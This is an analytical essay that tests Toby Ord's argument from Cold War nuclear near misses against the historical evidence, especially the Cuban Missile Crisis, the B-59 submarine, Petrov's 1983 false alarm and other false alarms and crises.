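# Nuclear near misses as evidence of high human-caused existential risk

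## Ord's argument from Cold War near misses

According to the argument from Cold War near misses, the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war without either government wanting it, and they escaped partly by luck. The human weaknesses behind those episodes remain while technology grows more destructive, so humanity now runs a high and rising risk of destroying itself. The best-known statement of this argument is Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020). Ord is a moral philosopher at Oxford University who first worked on global health and poverty. He helped start effective altruism, a movement of people who try to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible.

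In *The Precipice* (2020), a Future of Life Institute podcast interview about his book, Ord defined an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential" and an existential risk as the risk of such a catastrophe. Extinction is the clearest case, but an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation or a permanent dystopia would also count. Enormous disasters can fail to meet this definition. The Black Death may have killed one person in ten worldwide, but civilisation continued even in Europe, where it killed at least a quarter of the population.

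Anthropogenic risk is risk from human action, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, as opposed to natural risk from asteroids or volcanoes. A near miss is an event that could have led to nuclear war, or to another named catastrophe, but did not. By these definitions, a near miss of nuclear war is not necessarily a near miss of existential catastrophe, and much of the confusion about Ord's argument comes from treating the two as the same.

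### The premises

Ord tells the argument as history and does not number its steps. Written out, it has four premises:

1. Nuclear war could be an existential catastrophe.
2. Such a war came close although no leader wanted it.
3. Humanity avoided it partly by luck.
4. The human failings responsible persist while destructive power grows.

The conclusion is that anthropogenic risk is high and rising.

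The case that nuclear war could end humanity's prospects rests mainly on nuclear winter, the global cooling and crop failure that smoke from burning cities would cause. Firestorms would lift the smoke above the clouds, where rain could not wash it out. It would stay there for years, darkening the sky and cutting harvests even in countries far from the fighting. Millions of people could die in the explosions and billions more in the famine that followed. Ord's premise is only that nuclear war could end humanity's prospects. He told the Future of Life Institute that he guesses humanity would survive even a full-scale nuclear war.

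Ord then uses the Cold War near misses to challenge the expectation that leaders will always back down in time because nuclear war is in nobody's interest. The near misses are evidence of how governments behave under pressure. They cannot establish how bad a war would be or how people will handle technologies that did not exist in 1962, so Ord needs other evidence for those parts of his argument.

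### Why the long survival record does not help

Ord thinks humanity's survival so far is strong reassurance about natural risks. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If the risk of extinction had been 1% per century, the chance of lasting that long would have been 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or roughly one in 500 million, so the true natural risk must be much lower.

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) made this reasoning precise in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*. They assumed a constant extinction rate μ per year, so that the probability of surviving for t years is e^(−μt). If humanity has existed for 200,000 years, a rate of 1 in 14,000 per year would have given it a one-in-a-million chance of surviving this long, and they consider higher rates almost ruled out. A milder test, which rejects only rates that would have given humanity less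 than a one-in-ten chance, puts the limit at 1 in 87,000 per year, or about 0.1% per century.

The limits on natural risk may be distorted by an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only histories with survivors contain anyone to study them. Natural risk may be high, and present-day humans may just have been lucky. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this by modelling how long a species takes to become able to study its own past. If that ability arrives by chance at a constant rate, the limits loosen by less than a factor of two, because under a very high extinction rate, most of the few who survived long enough to study their past would have developed the ability early and would see only a short history. The bias becomes severe only if the ability takes a long and nearly fixed time to develop, which they find implausible.

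None of this applies to nuclear weapons, because the calculation assumes that the risk has stayed constant or fallen, and the paper states that "no similar guarantee" holds for dangers our ancestors did not face. Ord made the same point in an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, where he said that the couple of centuries since the Industrial Revolution are compatible with a risk of about 50% per century. The record for nuclear weapons is even shorter, at 75 years when the book appeared. With t = 75 in the formula above, an extinction rate of 3% a year still passes the one-in-ten test, and that rate compounds to about 95% over a century.

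Such a short record is just as consistent with very low risks. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that losing the reassurance does not show that anthropogenic risk is high, and he allowed that past survival may be evidence about human resilience in general. The case for high risk therefore needs other evidence, including near misses.

### The Cuban Missile Crisis

Ord discusses the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 in more detail than any other case. On Monday 22 October President John F. Kennedy announced on television that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. He promised full retaliation against the Soviet Union for any nuclear missile launched from the island against a country in the Western Hemisphere. His advisers drew up plans for an invasion and for air strikes on the 48 missiles they had found. On Wednesday the United States began a naval blockade and, for the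 first time, moved its nuclear forces to DEFCON 2, the alert level just below nuclear war. On Saturday a Soviet missile brought down an American U-2 reconnaissance plane over Cuba and killed the pilot. On Sunday the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that he would remove the missiles. Two days later he told the Czechoslovak party leader, Antonín Novotný, that "we were truly on the verge of war", according to minutes in the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022).

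Saturday was the most dangerous day. Kennedy had already agreed that if a U-2 were lost to enemy fire, the United States would strike Cuba at once, without reconvening his war council. When one was shot down, he called off the attack and sent a secret ultimatum instead. The Soviets had twenty-four hours to commit to removing the missiles, and if they shot down another plane in the meantime, the United States would launch air strikes immediately and almost surely invade afterward.

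According to Ord, Khrushchev could not guarantee the second condition. The Soviet general who shot down the U-2 had acted against Khrushchev's explicit orders. Khrushchev had even less control over the Cuban gunners, who had already hit one American plane on a low reconnaissance flight and wanted to shoot one down. Whether a war started now depended on anti-aircraft crews that neither leader controlled, and Khrushchev hurried to issue his statement before the morning flights resumed.

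An American attack would also have faced tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use in battle, not against distant cities. The Soviets had 158 nuclear warheads in Cuba, and more than 90 were for tactical weapons intended to destroy an invasion fleet before it could land. The Federation of American Scientists' *Cuban Missile Crisis* gives the same total and says an invasion would most likely have triggered their use against the landing forces and the US base at Guantanamo. American policymakers learned of these weapons only in January 1992, when General Anatoly Gribkov, who had planned the Soviet deployment, revealed them at a conference in Havana. According to the National Security Archive, historians have puzzled over the command arrangements ever since.

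Ord writes that Khrushchev had given the local Soviet commander the codes for the tactical weapons and the authority to fire them. After Kennedy's address, Khrushchev ordered that nobody use them without his permission, but he came to fear that his troops would disobey in the heat of battle, as they had disobeyed his orders about the spy planes. Ord argues that a conventional American attack was likely to bring a nuclear strike on American forces, that such a strike was extremely likely to bring a nuclear reply, and that the reply was highly likely to grow into full-scale war.

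This chain is one way to think about the escalation probability, the chance that a given near miss would have grown into nuclear war. Ord doesn't assign probabilities to the links. If each had an 80% chance, for illustration, an American attack would have had about a 50% chance of leading to full-scale war (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51). A 20% chance of an attack would then make the overall risk about 10%.

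The historian Sergey Radchenko gives a calmer account. In *‘Closer now than ever’*, a December 2024 interview with Meduza, he argued that neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev was at all likely to order a first strike. When Fidel Castro raised the idea in a message on 26 October, Khrushchev was horrified and talked about it for days. Radchenko also sees caution in how Khrushchev handled authority over the weapons in Cuba. As soon as Khrushchev realised what Kennedy was about to announce, he cabled the commander there, General Issa Pliev, and forbade him to use any nuclear weapons. But Radchenko thinks that if Kennedy had opened with an air strike and an invasion instead of a speech, war could have begun before the cable arrived, and Pliev might have used the tactical weapons in the confusion.

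*Warsaw Pact*, an essay on the lessons of the crisis for Soviet nuclear command, goes further and denies that Pliev had authority over medium-range or tactical nuclear missiles at any time during the crisis. If that is right, Ord's account of delegation is too strong, and the risk was that a commander under attack might have used nuclear weapons without permission. The link from invasion to nuclear use would then be weaker, but it would remain, since a Soviet general had just shot down an American plane against orders.

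Radchenko's reading fits the premise that war came close although no leader wanted it, but it puts some pressure on the claim about luck, which was only part of the reason war was avoided. Kennedy chose not to retaliate for the downed U-2, and Khrushchev chose to pull back Pliev's authority. Ord himself says that both men went to great lengths to stay clear of the brink. Luck mattered in events they did not control. No second plane came down before Sunday, and on the submarine B-59, according to the usual account, one officer's refusal stopped the launch of a nuclear torpedo. Even Kennedy's restraint was partly fortunate, since he did not know about the weapons that made it so important.

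### From 1962 to newer technologies

Ord extends his argument from the Cold War to the present using an idea from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who wrote that humanity had become powerful without becoming commensurately wise. Ord defines wisdom as the ability to make good decisions for humanity's future, both individually and collectively. He compares humanity to a sixteen-year-old, scaling the typical species' lifespan of about a million years to an eighty-year human life. In this comparison, humanity is strong enough to get into serious trouble and rarely thinks more than a few hours ahead.

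For nuclear weapons, he points to how quickly leaders might still have to decide whether to launch. Intercontinental missiles let each side destroy most of the other's missiles with about thirty minutes' warning, so both sides made many of their own ready to fire within ten minutes. This readiness allows launch on warning, a policy of firing missiles once sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. It also makes false alarms dangerous. The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov faced one in 1983, and they have continued since the Cold War ended.

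Radchenko gave Meduza some reasons to think that the United States and Russia, at least, have become better at managing nuclear crises since the Cuban missile crisis. In 1962 the Americans relied on U-2 photographs, and cloud over Cuba delayed their discovery of the missiles. Today satellites and signals intelligence detect nuclear movements at once, a hotline connects the two governments, and Russia informed Washington before it fired a new missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. These changes corrected faults that the 1962 crisis exposed. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a later update, Ord nonetheless concluded that nuclear risk had risen since he wrote the book. He cited Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the approaching expiry of New START (the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals) and the withdrawal of the MacArthur Foundation, which had provided about 45% of all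 funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction.

His wider claim is about technologies that have had no such history of repair. He expects the threats from biotechnology and artificial intelligence to resemble nuclear weapons in the ways that matter, in that they would follow from sudden breakthroughs and be controlled by a small number of actors. The institutions for managing them are weak. When the book came out, the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, had a staff of four. That is evidence of neglect, and it supports the premise more directly than any event in the Cuban missile crisis. The near misses alone cannot show whether people will repeat the mistakes of 1962 with a different technology, so that judgement rests on analogy.

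### What the estimates measure

Participants in the crisis disagreed widely about how likely war had been. Kennedy told an adviser that the chance was "somewhere between one out of three and even". The day after the crisis ended, Paul Nitze, who advised the war council, put it at 10% and thought everyone else on the council would have put it higher. *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2022) collects opinions that contradict him. Douglas Dillon, a member of the council, recalled no real risk of a nuclear exchange, and Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the risk at one in 100. Hellman warns that participants sometimes had motives to downplay the danger and sometimes to exaggerate it. None of these Americans knew at the time about the tactical weapons or the torpedo on B-59.

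Ord thinks Kennedy and Nitze were somewhat too pessimistic given what they knew. After accounting for information revealed later, however, his estimate is in the same range as theirs, at 10–50%. Hellman's figure is above 10%. These are informed judgements that nobody can check against a frequency.

The book and the interview with Wiblin and colleagues give several other estimates, and each is the chance of something different.

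| Chance of what | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war with the Soviet Union | Cuban Missile Crisis | 10–50% |
| Extinction or unrecoverable collapse, from any cause | Twentieth century | About 1 in 100 |
| Full-scale nuclear war | Next hundred years | 5% |
| End of human potential, if that war happens | Next hundred years | 2% |
| Existential catastrophe through nuclear war | Next hundred years | 1 in 1,000 |
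| Existential catastrophe from any cause | This century | About 1 in 6 |

The 1 in 1,000 is the product of the two rows above it (5% × 2% = 0.1%). Ord insists on this kind of multiplication because treating the chance of nuclear war as the chance of the end of humanity would be, he writes, "a large and needless exaggeration".

The same calculation for the 1962 crisis multiplies a 10–50% chance of nuclear war by a 2% chance that such a war would cause existential catastrophe, which gives a 0.2–1% chance (1 in 500 to 1 in 100) that the crisis would have ended in one. This is only a rough estimate, because Ord gave the 2% figure for a future war, not one fought with the arsenals of 1962. The result fits his estimate of 1 in 100 for the twentieth century, but at the top of the range this crisis alone would account for all of that risk, leaving none for the rest of the Cold War.

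Ord's figure of 1 in 6 already allows for efforts to reduce the danger. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he would say 1 in 3 if humanity kept mostly ignoring these risks. He calls such numbers subjective and accurate to an order of magnitude at best, and he does not claim that his evidence compels readers to accept them. At a risk of 1 in 6 per century, humanity would have only about a 16% chance of getting through ten centuries, so he concludes that a period of such high risk cannot last long.

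Nuclear war makes up less than 1% of Ord's 1 in 6 total. Most of the total comes from engineered pandemics and unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human interests. Ord puts the risk from unaligned AI at 1 in 10. The near misses therefore bear on the total almost entirely through the premise that the failings of 1962 persist and will recur when people handle newer technologies.

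## How accurate the Arkhipov and Petrov stories are

The two best-known stories of one person preventing a nuclear war are those of Vasily Arkhipov and Stanislav Petrov. In the popular versions, Arkhipov refused to let his captain fire a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban Missile Crisis, and Petrov dismissed a computer warning of American missiles in 1983. Something dangerous probably happened in both cases, but the evidence that either man alone prevented a nuclear war is much weaker.

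### What happened on B-59

On 1 October 1962 four Soviet diesel submarines left their Arctic base for Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo. Ord opens *The Precipice* with what happened on one of them, B-59, on 27 October. An American warship found the submarine and dropped low-explosive depth charges as warning shots to force it to surface. The crew had no radio contact and did not know whether war had begun. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered them to prepare the nuclear torpedo. In Ord's telling, Savitsky needed the consent of the political officer, who held half of the firing key, and the officer agreed. That would have been enough on any of the other three submarines. But "by the purest luck" B-59 also carried Arkhipov, whom Ord describes as the commander of the whole flotilla, so Savitsky needed his consent too. Arkhipov refused, calmed Savitsky and persuaded him to surface.

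Ord is careful to say that nobody knows precisely what would have happened if Arkhipov had agreed, that Savitsky might not have gone through with it, and that Arkhipov "may have prevented" an all-out nuclear war. He is less careful about the events on board, which he presents as settled fact. He sends readers who want qualifications to his endnotes, but the notes to this passage contain only references. He cites a 2012 publication by three researchers at the National Security Archive for Savitsky's outburst, and a 2017 book by Daniel Ellsberg, a former American nuclear war planner, for Arkhipov's refusal.

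Savitsky's words come from Vadim Orlov, then 25, who led a nine-man radio-interception team on the submarine. In *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, he described 14 American ships closing in while the batteries ran down. Most compartments were at 45–50 °C, carbon dioxide was near a lethal level, and the duty officers fainted one after another. After about four hours, an explosion stronger than the earlier ones convinced the crew that they were about to die. Savitsky, exhausted and unable to reach the General Staff, summoned the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo, told him to make it ready, and shouted, "We will die, but we will sink them all."

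Orlov's account ends differently from Ord's. Savitsky "was able to rein in his wrath", consulted Arkhipov and the deputy political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface. Orlov does not mention a key, a vote, Maslennikov's consent or a refusal by Arkhipov. Arkhipov may well have argued against firing when Savitsky consulted him, but in Orlov's account the captain made the decision.

Arkhipov placed the danger later, after B-59 had surfaced. His only known public statement about the incident is a talk he gave in Moscow on 14 October 1997, which the National Security Archive (2022) published in English. He was responding to a 1995 newspaper article based on Orlov's memories, which he saw as part of a plot to defame Soviet commanders. According to Arkhipov, he and Savitsky climbed to the conning tower at night and met searchlights, planes passing 20–30 metres overhead, more than 300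 rounds of cannon fire and destroyers cutting across their path. Savitsky was blinded and could not understand what was happening. Arkhipov said that a commander in that position could have instinctively ordered an emergency dive, and that once the boat was underwater nobody would have asked whether the plane had been firing at it or past it. Within a couple of minutes "it became clear" that the plane was firing past them. Arkhipov did not mention his own part, and he used the word "nuclear" only when referring to the article's headline.

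Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines and so was not on board, told the Archive's Svetlana Savranskaya a fuller version in 2012. Savitsky thought war had started and called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo to be prepared. He could not get below quickly because the signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking, so he called Savitsky back and calmed him down. According to Ketov, the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

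The submarine's torpedo officer, Anatoly Leonenko, and its navigator, Viktor Mikhailov, also left recollections, although neither saw the exchange on the tower. Peace News, a British pacifist newspaper, summarises how the historian Serhii Plokhy used them in his book *Nuclear Folly*. In this version, Savitsky gave the order twice, once underwater, as Orlov remembered, and once after an American patrol plane had fired tracer bullets near the surfaced submarine and dropped blinding flares for its cameras. The second time, he went down to the control room and told the crew to prepare to fire at the destroyer *Cony*. The signals officer, following him, got stuck with his searchlight. Arkhipov, still on the bridge, saw the *Cony* flashing an apology for the plane's behaviour. He shouted down to stop, and the crew closed the torpedo tube doors. Gary Slaughter, the American sailor who sent the apology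 on his captain's orders, also remembered the flashes.

### Where the accounts conflict

Orlov and Arkhipov could both be right about when the danger came if there were two dangerous moments, one underwater and one on the surface. But the accounts cannot all be right about whether the order reached the torpedo crew. Ketov said it did not. Orlov remembered Savitsky giving it to the torpedo officer in person, and in Plokhy's version the crew had already opened the tube doors. Orlov and Leonenko were on the submarine and Ketov was not, so their testimony should count for more on this point. However, Orlov's story became public more than thirty years after the event, and the later witnesses spoke after that, so their accounts may not be independent of his.

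None of these men describes the central scene in Ord's version, in which the political officer consents and Arkhipov alone withholds permission. Peace News also says that Savitsky needed both officers' agreement, but it names no witness for the rule. There was probably little on board to stop a determined crew from firing a nuclear torpedo. According to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025) by Pavel Podvig, a senior researcher at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, crews had custody of their nuclear torpedoes at sea, and Soviet weapons of the period did not yet have devices to block unauthorised use. Moscow therefore relied mainly on orders and discipline, though this does not rule out a key shared between officers.

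Ord also wrongly describes Arkhipov as commander of the flotilla. The Archive identifies him as chief of staff of the submarine brigade. This matters because Ord derives the extra veto from that command, though a chief of staff could still have had a great deal of influence over an exhausted captain. Arkhipov's presence was less of a fluke than Ord's wording suggests. Orlov recalled that officers from brigade headquarters travelled on the boats, though it was chance that Arkhipov was on this one.

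### How strong the evidence is

Some of the Arkhipov story is well documented. A Soviet report of 25 September 1962 records the plan to give each submarine one nuclear torpedo. The logbooks of American destroyers record the chase, the practice depth charges and the surfacing of B-59 on the evening of 27 October. However, accounts of what the officers said to each other rest only on recollections.

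In December 1962 the Soviet commanders drafted a report for a debriefing in Moscow. The Archive thinks Arkhipov probably wrote the text. In it the commanders complain of overwhelming American forces and claim that an American torpedo narrowly missed another of the submarines, B-36, but they don't mention an incident on B-59. The Archive infers that they meant to keep the matter secret, and they had a clear motive to do so if a captain had come close to using a nuclear weapon without orders. But they would also have had nothing to report if no incident had happened, so the omission is weak evidence either way.

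Radchenko hoped that files Russia's defence ministry released in 2022 would settle the question, but they contained nothing about Arkhipov. He told Meduza that this proves nothing, because a report from the submarine may still exist in the archives. But he finds the evidence unconvincing because all of it is oral history.

The Archive thinks the core of the story is sound, and its best evidence is Arkhipov's talk. Arkhipov resented the publicity and wanted to protect the navy's reputation, so he had a strong reason to deny the story if it was false. Instead he described how a captain in Savitsky's position might have dived and treated the encounter as war. The Archive reads this as implicit confirmation, and adds that Orlov, Ketov, Leonenko and Mikhailov all say Savitsky called for the torpedo. Together, this evidence makes a fairly strong case that Savitsky gave the order or tried to.

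The evidence that Arkhipov stopped Savitsky is weaker. Arkhipov never claimed to have done so, and the people who credit him with it did not see the exchange on the tower. The National Security Archive has also become more measured. In 2002 its director, Thomas Blanton, said Arkhipov "saved the world". By 2022 the Archive wrote that he "helped" Savitsky avoid a potentially catastrophic decision, and complained about the "sensationalist accounts" the episode had inspired.

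Ord's argument does not depend on Arkhipov's veto. If the danger arose while the submarine was on the surface, the outcome depended on who was still on the bridge and whether he saw a signal lamp in time, which is at least as much a matter of luck as Arkhipov's posting to the submarine. It also depended on the good sense of the *Cony*'s captain, who chose to apologise without knowing that the submarine had a nuclear weapon.

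### What Petrov did

In the early hours of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, the control centre near Moscow for the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. The satellites watched the edge of the Earth, where a rising missile would stand out against black space. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* explains that the designers expected this viewing angle to reduce the number of natural phenomena that could be mistaken for a launch. That night the system reported one missile launched from the United States, then four more, and rated the warning as highly reliable.

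Chatham House, the London foreign policy institute, has reconstructed what Petrov did next, mainly from his interviews. He checked the readings from other satellites, and they matched the warning. Poor weather prevented visual confirmation. But radar showed nothing, and all the missiles appeared to come from a single base. Petrov had learned in training that an American attack would involve hundreds of missiles, not five. He also knew that the warning system had been rushed into service, and he had spent weeks debugging its main computer. The warning's very high reliability rating made him more suspicious, because he did not think the system could justify it in those conditions. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm, though he later put the odds that the attack was real at 50/50.

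Petrov was right that the alarm was false. According to an analysis on armscontrol.ru, the likely cause was sunlight. Near the autumn equinox, the sun, a satellite and the American missile fields could line up so that high clouds reflected sunlight toward the satellite, whose sensors registered the glare as missiles.

Retellings often change what Petrov did. The Arms Control Association writes that Petrov later described defying protocol and refusing to pass the alert to Moscow. Radchenko also told Meduza that Petrov decided not to inform his superiors, though Radchenko found the evidence for the episode a little unreliable. Podvig sees no reason to doubt Petrov's account, but says Petrov reported the alarm along with his judgement that it was false. Evidence for the alarm also comes from Yuri Votintsev, a retired Soviet general who mentioned it in his memoirs in the 1990s, and from a semi-official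 Russian history. The history dates the alarm to July 1983 and says it led to a "stern conversation" between the defence minister and the system's chief designer. The alarm is therefore better supported by evidence than anything said aboard B-59.

### Whether the Soviet Union would have launched

The claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war assumes that the Soviet Union would have launched its missiles on a warning alone. Podvig disputes this on the website of his Russian Nuclear Forces Project, arguing that the Soviet Union did not have a policy of launch on warning in 1983. In the late 1960s a high-level commission had considered several strategies and recommended "deep second strike", which meant absorbing an attack and retaliating with whatever survived. One reason was that, because of its geography, the Soviet Union had no radars far enough forward to give its leaders time to decide,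 and satellites added little. Another was that American missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough to destroy most of the Soviet force on the ground.

The launch procedure followed from this choice. In peacetime, Soviet missile forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. If the General Staff judged an alarm valid, it would arrange a conference call that probably included the General Secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they would issue a "preliminary command", which opened the communication channels through which a launch order could be sent. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. By 1983 the military was working towards firing while an attack was still under way, but that plan also required detonations first.

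A rule like this protects well against false alarms, because no missiles land in a false alarm. If everyone above Petrov had believed the satellites, the expected impact time would still have passed without an explosion.

Podvig also counts at least three levels of assessment between Petrov's satellite centre and a launch decision: the command centres of the early-warning army and the Air Defence Forces, and then the General Staff. He writes in his post that the alarm went up this chain automatically, so Petrov could not have held it back. "Nobody would've pressed the button," Podvig told Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*.

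He is more cautious about the automatic alarm in his 2025 paper. He says lower command centres may have had to confirm an alarm before it reached the General Staff, although the system may have forwarded some kinds, such as a "massive launch", immediately. An alarm for five missiles might not have been forwarded immediately. If lower command centres did have to confirm it, Petrov's judgement mattered more than the post implies.

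Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command systems, took a darker view of Soviet policy. In *Mad Fiction* (2014), he wrote that the Soviets had followed the United States in adopting launch on warning. He argued that a small number of warheads could have killed either country's leaders or cut them off from their forces, so neither country could count on retaliating. He thought that by the end of the Cold War both sides preferred to strike first in a crisis.

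Blair and Podvig disagree mainly about how confident Soviet leaders were that they could hit back. Podvig points to the backup command posts and to a system called Perimeter, whose rockets could send launch orders directly to surviving silos. He also cites the assumption in a Soviet document that only about 15% of mobile launchers would survive an attack but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. A government that accepted such losses had less reason to fire early.

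Soviet fears in 1983 give some support to Blair. Soviet documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that senior figures in the intelligence services, the military and the Politburo feared, to varying degrees, a Western first strike under cover of that autumn's NATO exercises. On 1 September Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner that they took for an American spy plane, killing all 269 people on board. Leaders this fearful might have been quicker to believe an alarm. Chatham House concludes that the Petrov incident could very easily have led to nuclear war. But it also accepts that Soviet policy was probably to launch only under attack, and it does not explain how a false alarm of five missiles would have met that condition.

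Podvig has the better case on the policy itself. He describes the procedure step by step and explains how it came about, while Blair's review doesn't say when launch on warning was adopted or cite a Soviet document for it. But Podvig acknowledges that the written record of Soviet nuclear accidents is almost non-existent, so historians depend on memoirs and interviews. He also says that the system could technically have launched on warning alone, though he thinks this would have been extremely risky. And a procedure designed in calm conditions is only a partial guide to what frightened leaders would have done. Podvig concedes that "we simply don't know what would have happened" if Petrov had kept silent or confirmed the attack.

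The reassurance about 1983 may not apply today. Since 2020, Russia has reserved the right in its published doctrine to use nuclear weapons if it receives reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way. Podvig suspects that the underlying procedure has changed little and that the statement may be meant to leave an attacker uncertain.

### The alleged launch order on Okinawa

Ord is much more cautious about a story from the American side of the missile crisis. An Air Force captain named Bassett is said to have received an order to launch nuclear missiles from Okinawa. He was suspicious because the alert level had not reached DEFCON 1, the level for war. He sent two men to the neighbouring launch centre with orders to shoot the lieutenant there if he tried to launch without confirmation. Then he telephoned the operations centre to ask for either DEFCON 1 or an order to stand down, and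 he received the order to stand down.

*How close is humanity to destroying itself?* (Chivers, 2020), a review of Ord's book for *The Spectator*, presented the Okinawa story as fact. *My review of Tom Chivers' review of Toby Ord's The Precipice*, a reply on an effective altruism forum, pointed out that Ord had not. Ord reports that other people who say they were at the Okinawa bases have challenged the account. He sees some circumstantial evidence for it, but writes that until further confirmation "no one should rely on it in their thinking about close calls". The B-59 story has better support, with several witnesses and an admission of sorts from Arkhipov, but Ord's account of it would have benefited from some of the same caution.

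### Sorting the claims

| Claim | Standing | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| American ships forced B-59 to surface while it carried a nuclear torpedo | Well supported | American logbooks and Soviet planning records |
| Savitsky ordered the torpedo readied | Disputed, but probable | Several recollections agree; no document records it |
| The order reached the torpedo crew | Disputed | Orlov and Leonenko against Ketov |
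| Arkhipov calmed Savitsky down | Disputed, but plausible | Second-hand testimony; Arkhipov never claimed it |
| The political officer consented and Arkhipov alone vetoed the launch | Unsupported | None of the witnesses describes it |
| Arkhipov commanded the flotilla | Unsupported | He was the brigade's chief of staff |
| Petrov reported a satellite warning as a false alarm | Well supported | His interviews, with other evidence for the alarm itself |
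| The alarm went up the chain automatically | Disputed | Podvig himself is more guarded in his 2025 paper |
| The Soviet Union had a launch-on-warning policy in 1983 | Disputed, and doubtful | Podvig's detailed account against Blair's brief one |
| Nuclear war would have followed if Petrov had confirmed the attack | Unsupported | Several levels of command and a wait for detonations still lay ahead |
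| A captain on Okinawa refused a mistaken launch order | Disputed | Others who say they were there challenge it |

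## What near misses show about the chance of war and extinction

B-59 and Petrov's alarm are two of several dozen possible near misses that researchers have collected. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) lists 60. The number of incidents alone doesn't show that nuclear war was likely or that people were lucky to avoid it, because a faulty computer chip and the Cuban Missile Crisis each count as one incident, although the crisis was far more dangerous.

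### Crises, false alarms and weapon accidents

Lists of near misses often mix crises, false alarms and weapon accidents. In a crisis, such as Cuba in 1962 or the fighting between India and Pakistan at Kargil in 1999, governments are in a real conflict, and either side may deliberately escalate or may lose control of its forces. In a false alarm, a government's warning system or officers report an attack that is not happening. In a weapon accident, a crew loses or damages a nuclear weapon, or moves one without realising it. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014) reports that in August 2007 an American B-52 flew between two air bases with six nuclear-armed cruise missiles, apparently without its crew knowing.

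Weapon accidents can be deadly, but they are not near-wars, because nobody involved thinks an enemy is attacking. An accident could start a war only if a weapon exploded and someone mistook the explosion for an attack. In 1981 the US Defense Department published summaries of 32 accidents with American nuclear weapons, and at least one retelling of Ord's book misdescribes them as 32 occasions when Cold War tensions almost led to nuclear war.

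False alarms are closer to war because they can reach people with the power to launch. On 9 November 1979, test data simulating a Soviet attack entered the live warning system at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for missiles. Staff checked a separate radar system, which showed no attack, and found that someone had left an exercise tape in the computer. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to ask President Jimmy Carter "what kind of mechanism" allowed such incidents.

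Another alarm followed within a year. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), an article on the website of Podvig's Russian Nuclear Forces Project, reconstructs it from declassified documents. At 2:25 a.m. on 3 June 1980 a display at Strategic Air Command, the headquarters of the American bomber force, showed two incoming missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. Within about two minutes a duty controller had sent bomber crews to their planes and told them to start the engines. At 2:28 NORAD reported that no sensor had detected anything, but the displays kept showing false numbers. At 2:49 a Pentagon duty officer called a Threat Assessment Conference, which brings in senior commanders, although every command post already believed the data were wrong. An airborne command post took off in the Pacific. The alert ended after 33 minutes.

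A 47-cent chip caused the false alarm by inserting the digit 2 at random into messages reporting the number of incoming missiles. NORAD restored the same computer configuration to study the fault. The error came back on 6 June, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

Nobody convened a Missile Attack Conference, the call that would have brought in the president. But Lewis and colleagues write that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was within a minute of telling Carter about 2,200 missiles when he learned that no other system had detected them. If both accounts are right, the false report went much further up the chain than it should have, given that the officers closest to the sensors did not believe it.

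On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a research rocket launched from Norway and thought it might be a missile. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached them. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had for the first time used his nuclear briefcase, which links the president to military commanders.

### Luck or a working system

Lewis and colleagues studied 13 cases, leaving out weapon accidents, and concluded that "the world has, indeed, been lucky". They argue that individuals prevented disaster several times, often by breaking the rules. One of these people was Gervase Cowell, the head of British intelligence in Moscow. In November 1962 he received the telephone signal that Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer spying for the West, was supposed to use to warn of an attack. Cowell guessed correctly that the Soviets had arrested Penkovsky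 and broken his codes, and decided not to pass the warning to London.

Bruno Tertrais, a French defence analyst, came to the opposite conclusion. In *“On the Brink”—Really?* (2017), he reviewed 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents. He found that the people in charge of nuclear weapons had been careful, with rare exceptions, and that none of the incidents came very close to nuclear war. The historian Francis Gavin takes a position between the two. In *How Dangerous?* (2020), he writes that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban Missile Crisis.

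Some of this disagreement is about individual cases. Lewis and colleagues include the 1973 Arab–Israeli war, when Israel's defence minister, Moshe Dayan, reportedly asked to prepare a demonstration of nuclear weapons and Prime Minister Golda Meir refused. Her refusal makes the case weak evidence that anyone nearly used them. Lewis and colleagues also include Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that rehearsed a nuclear attack while Soviet agents were under orders to look for signs of a real one. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), the historian Simon Miles used Warsaw Pact archives to argue that the exercise did not bring the two sides close to war.

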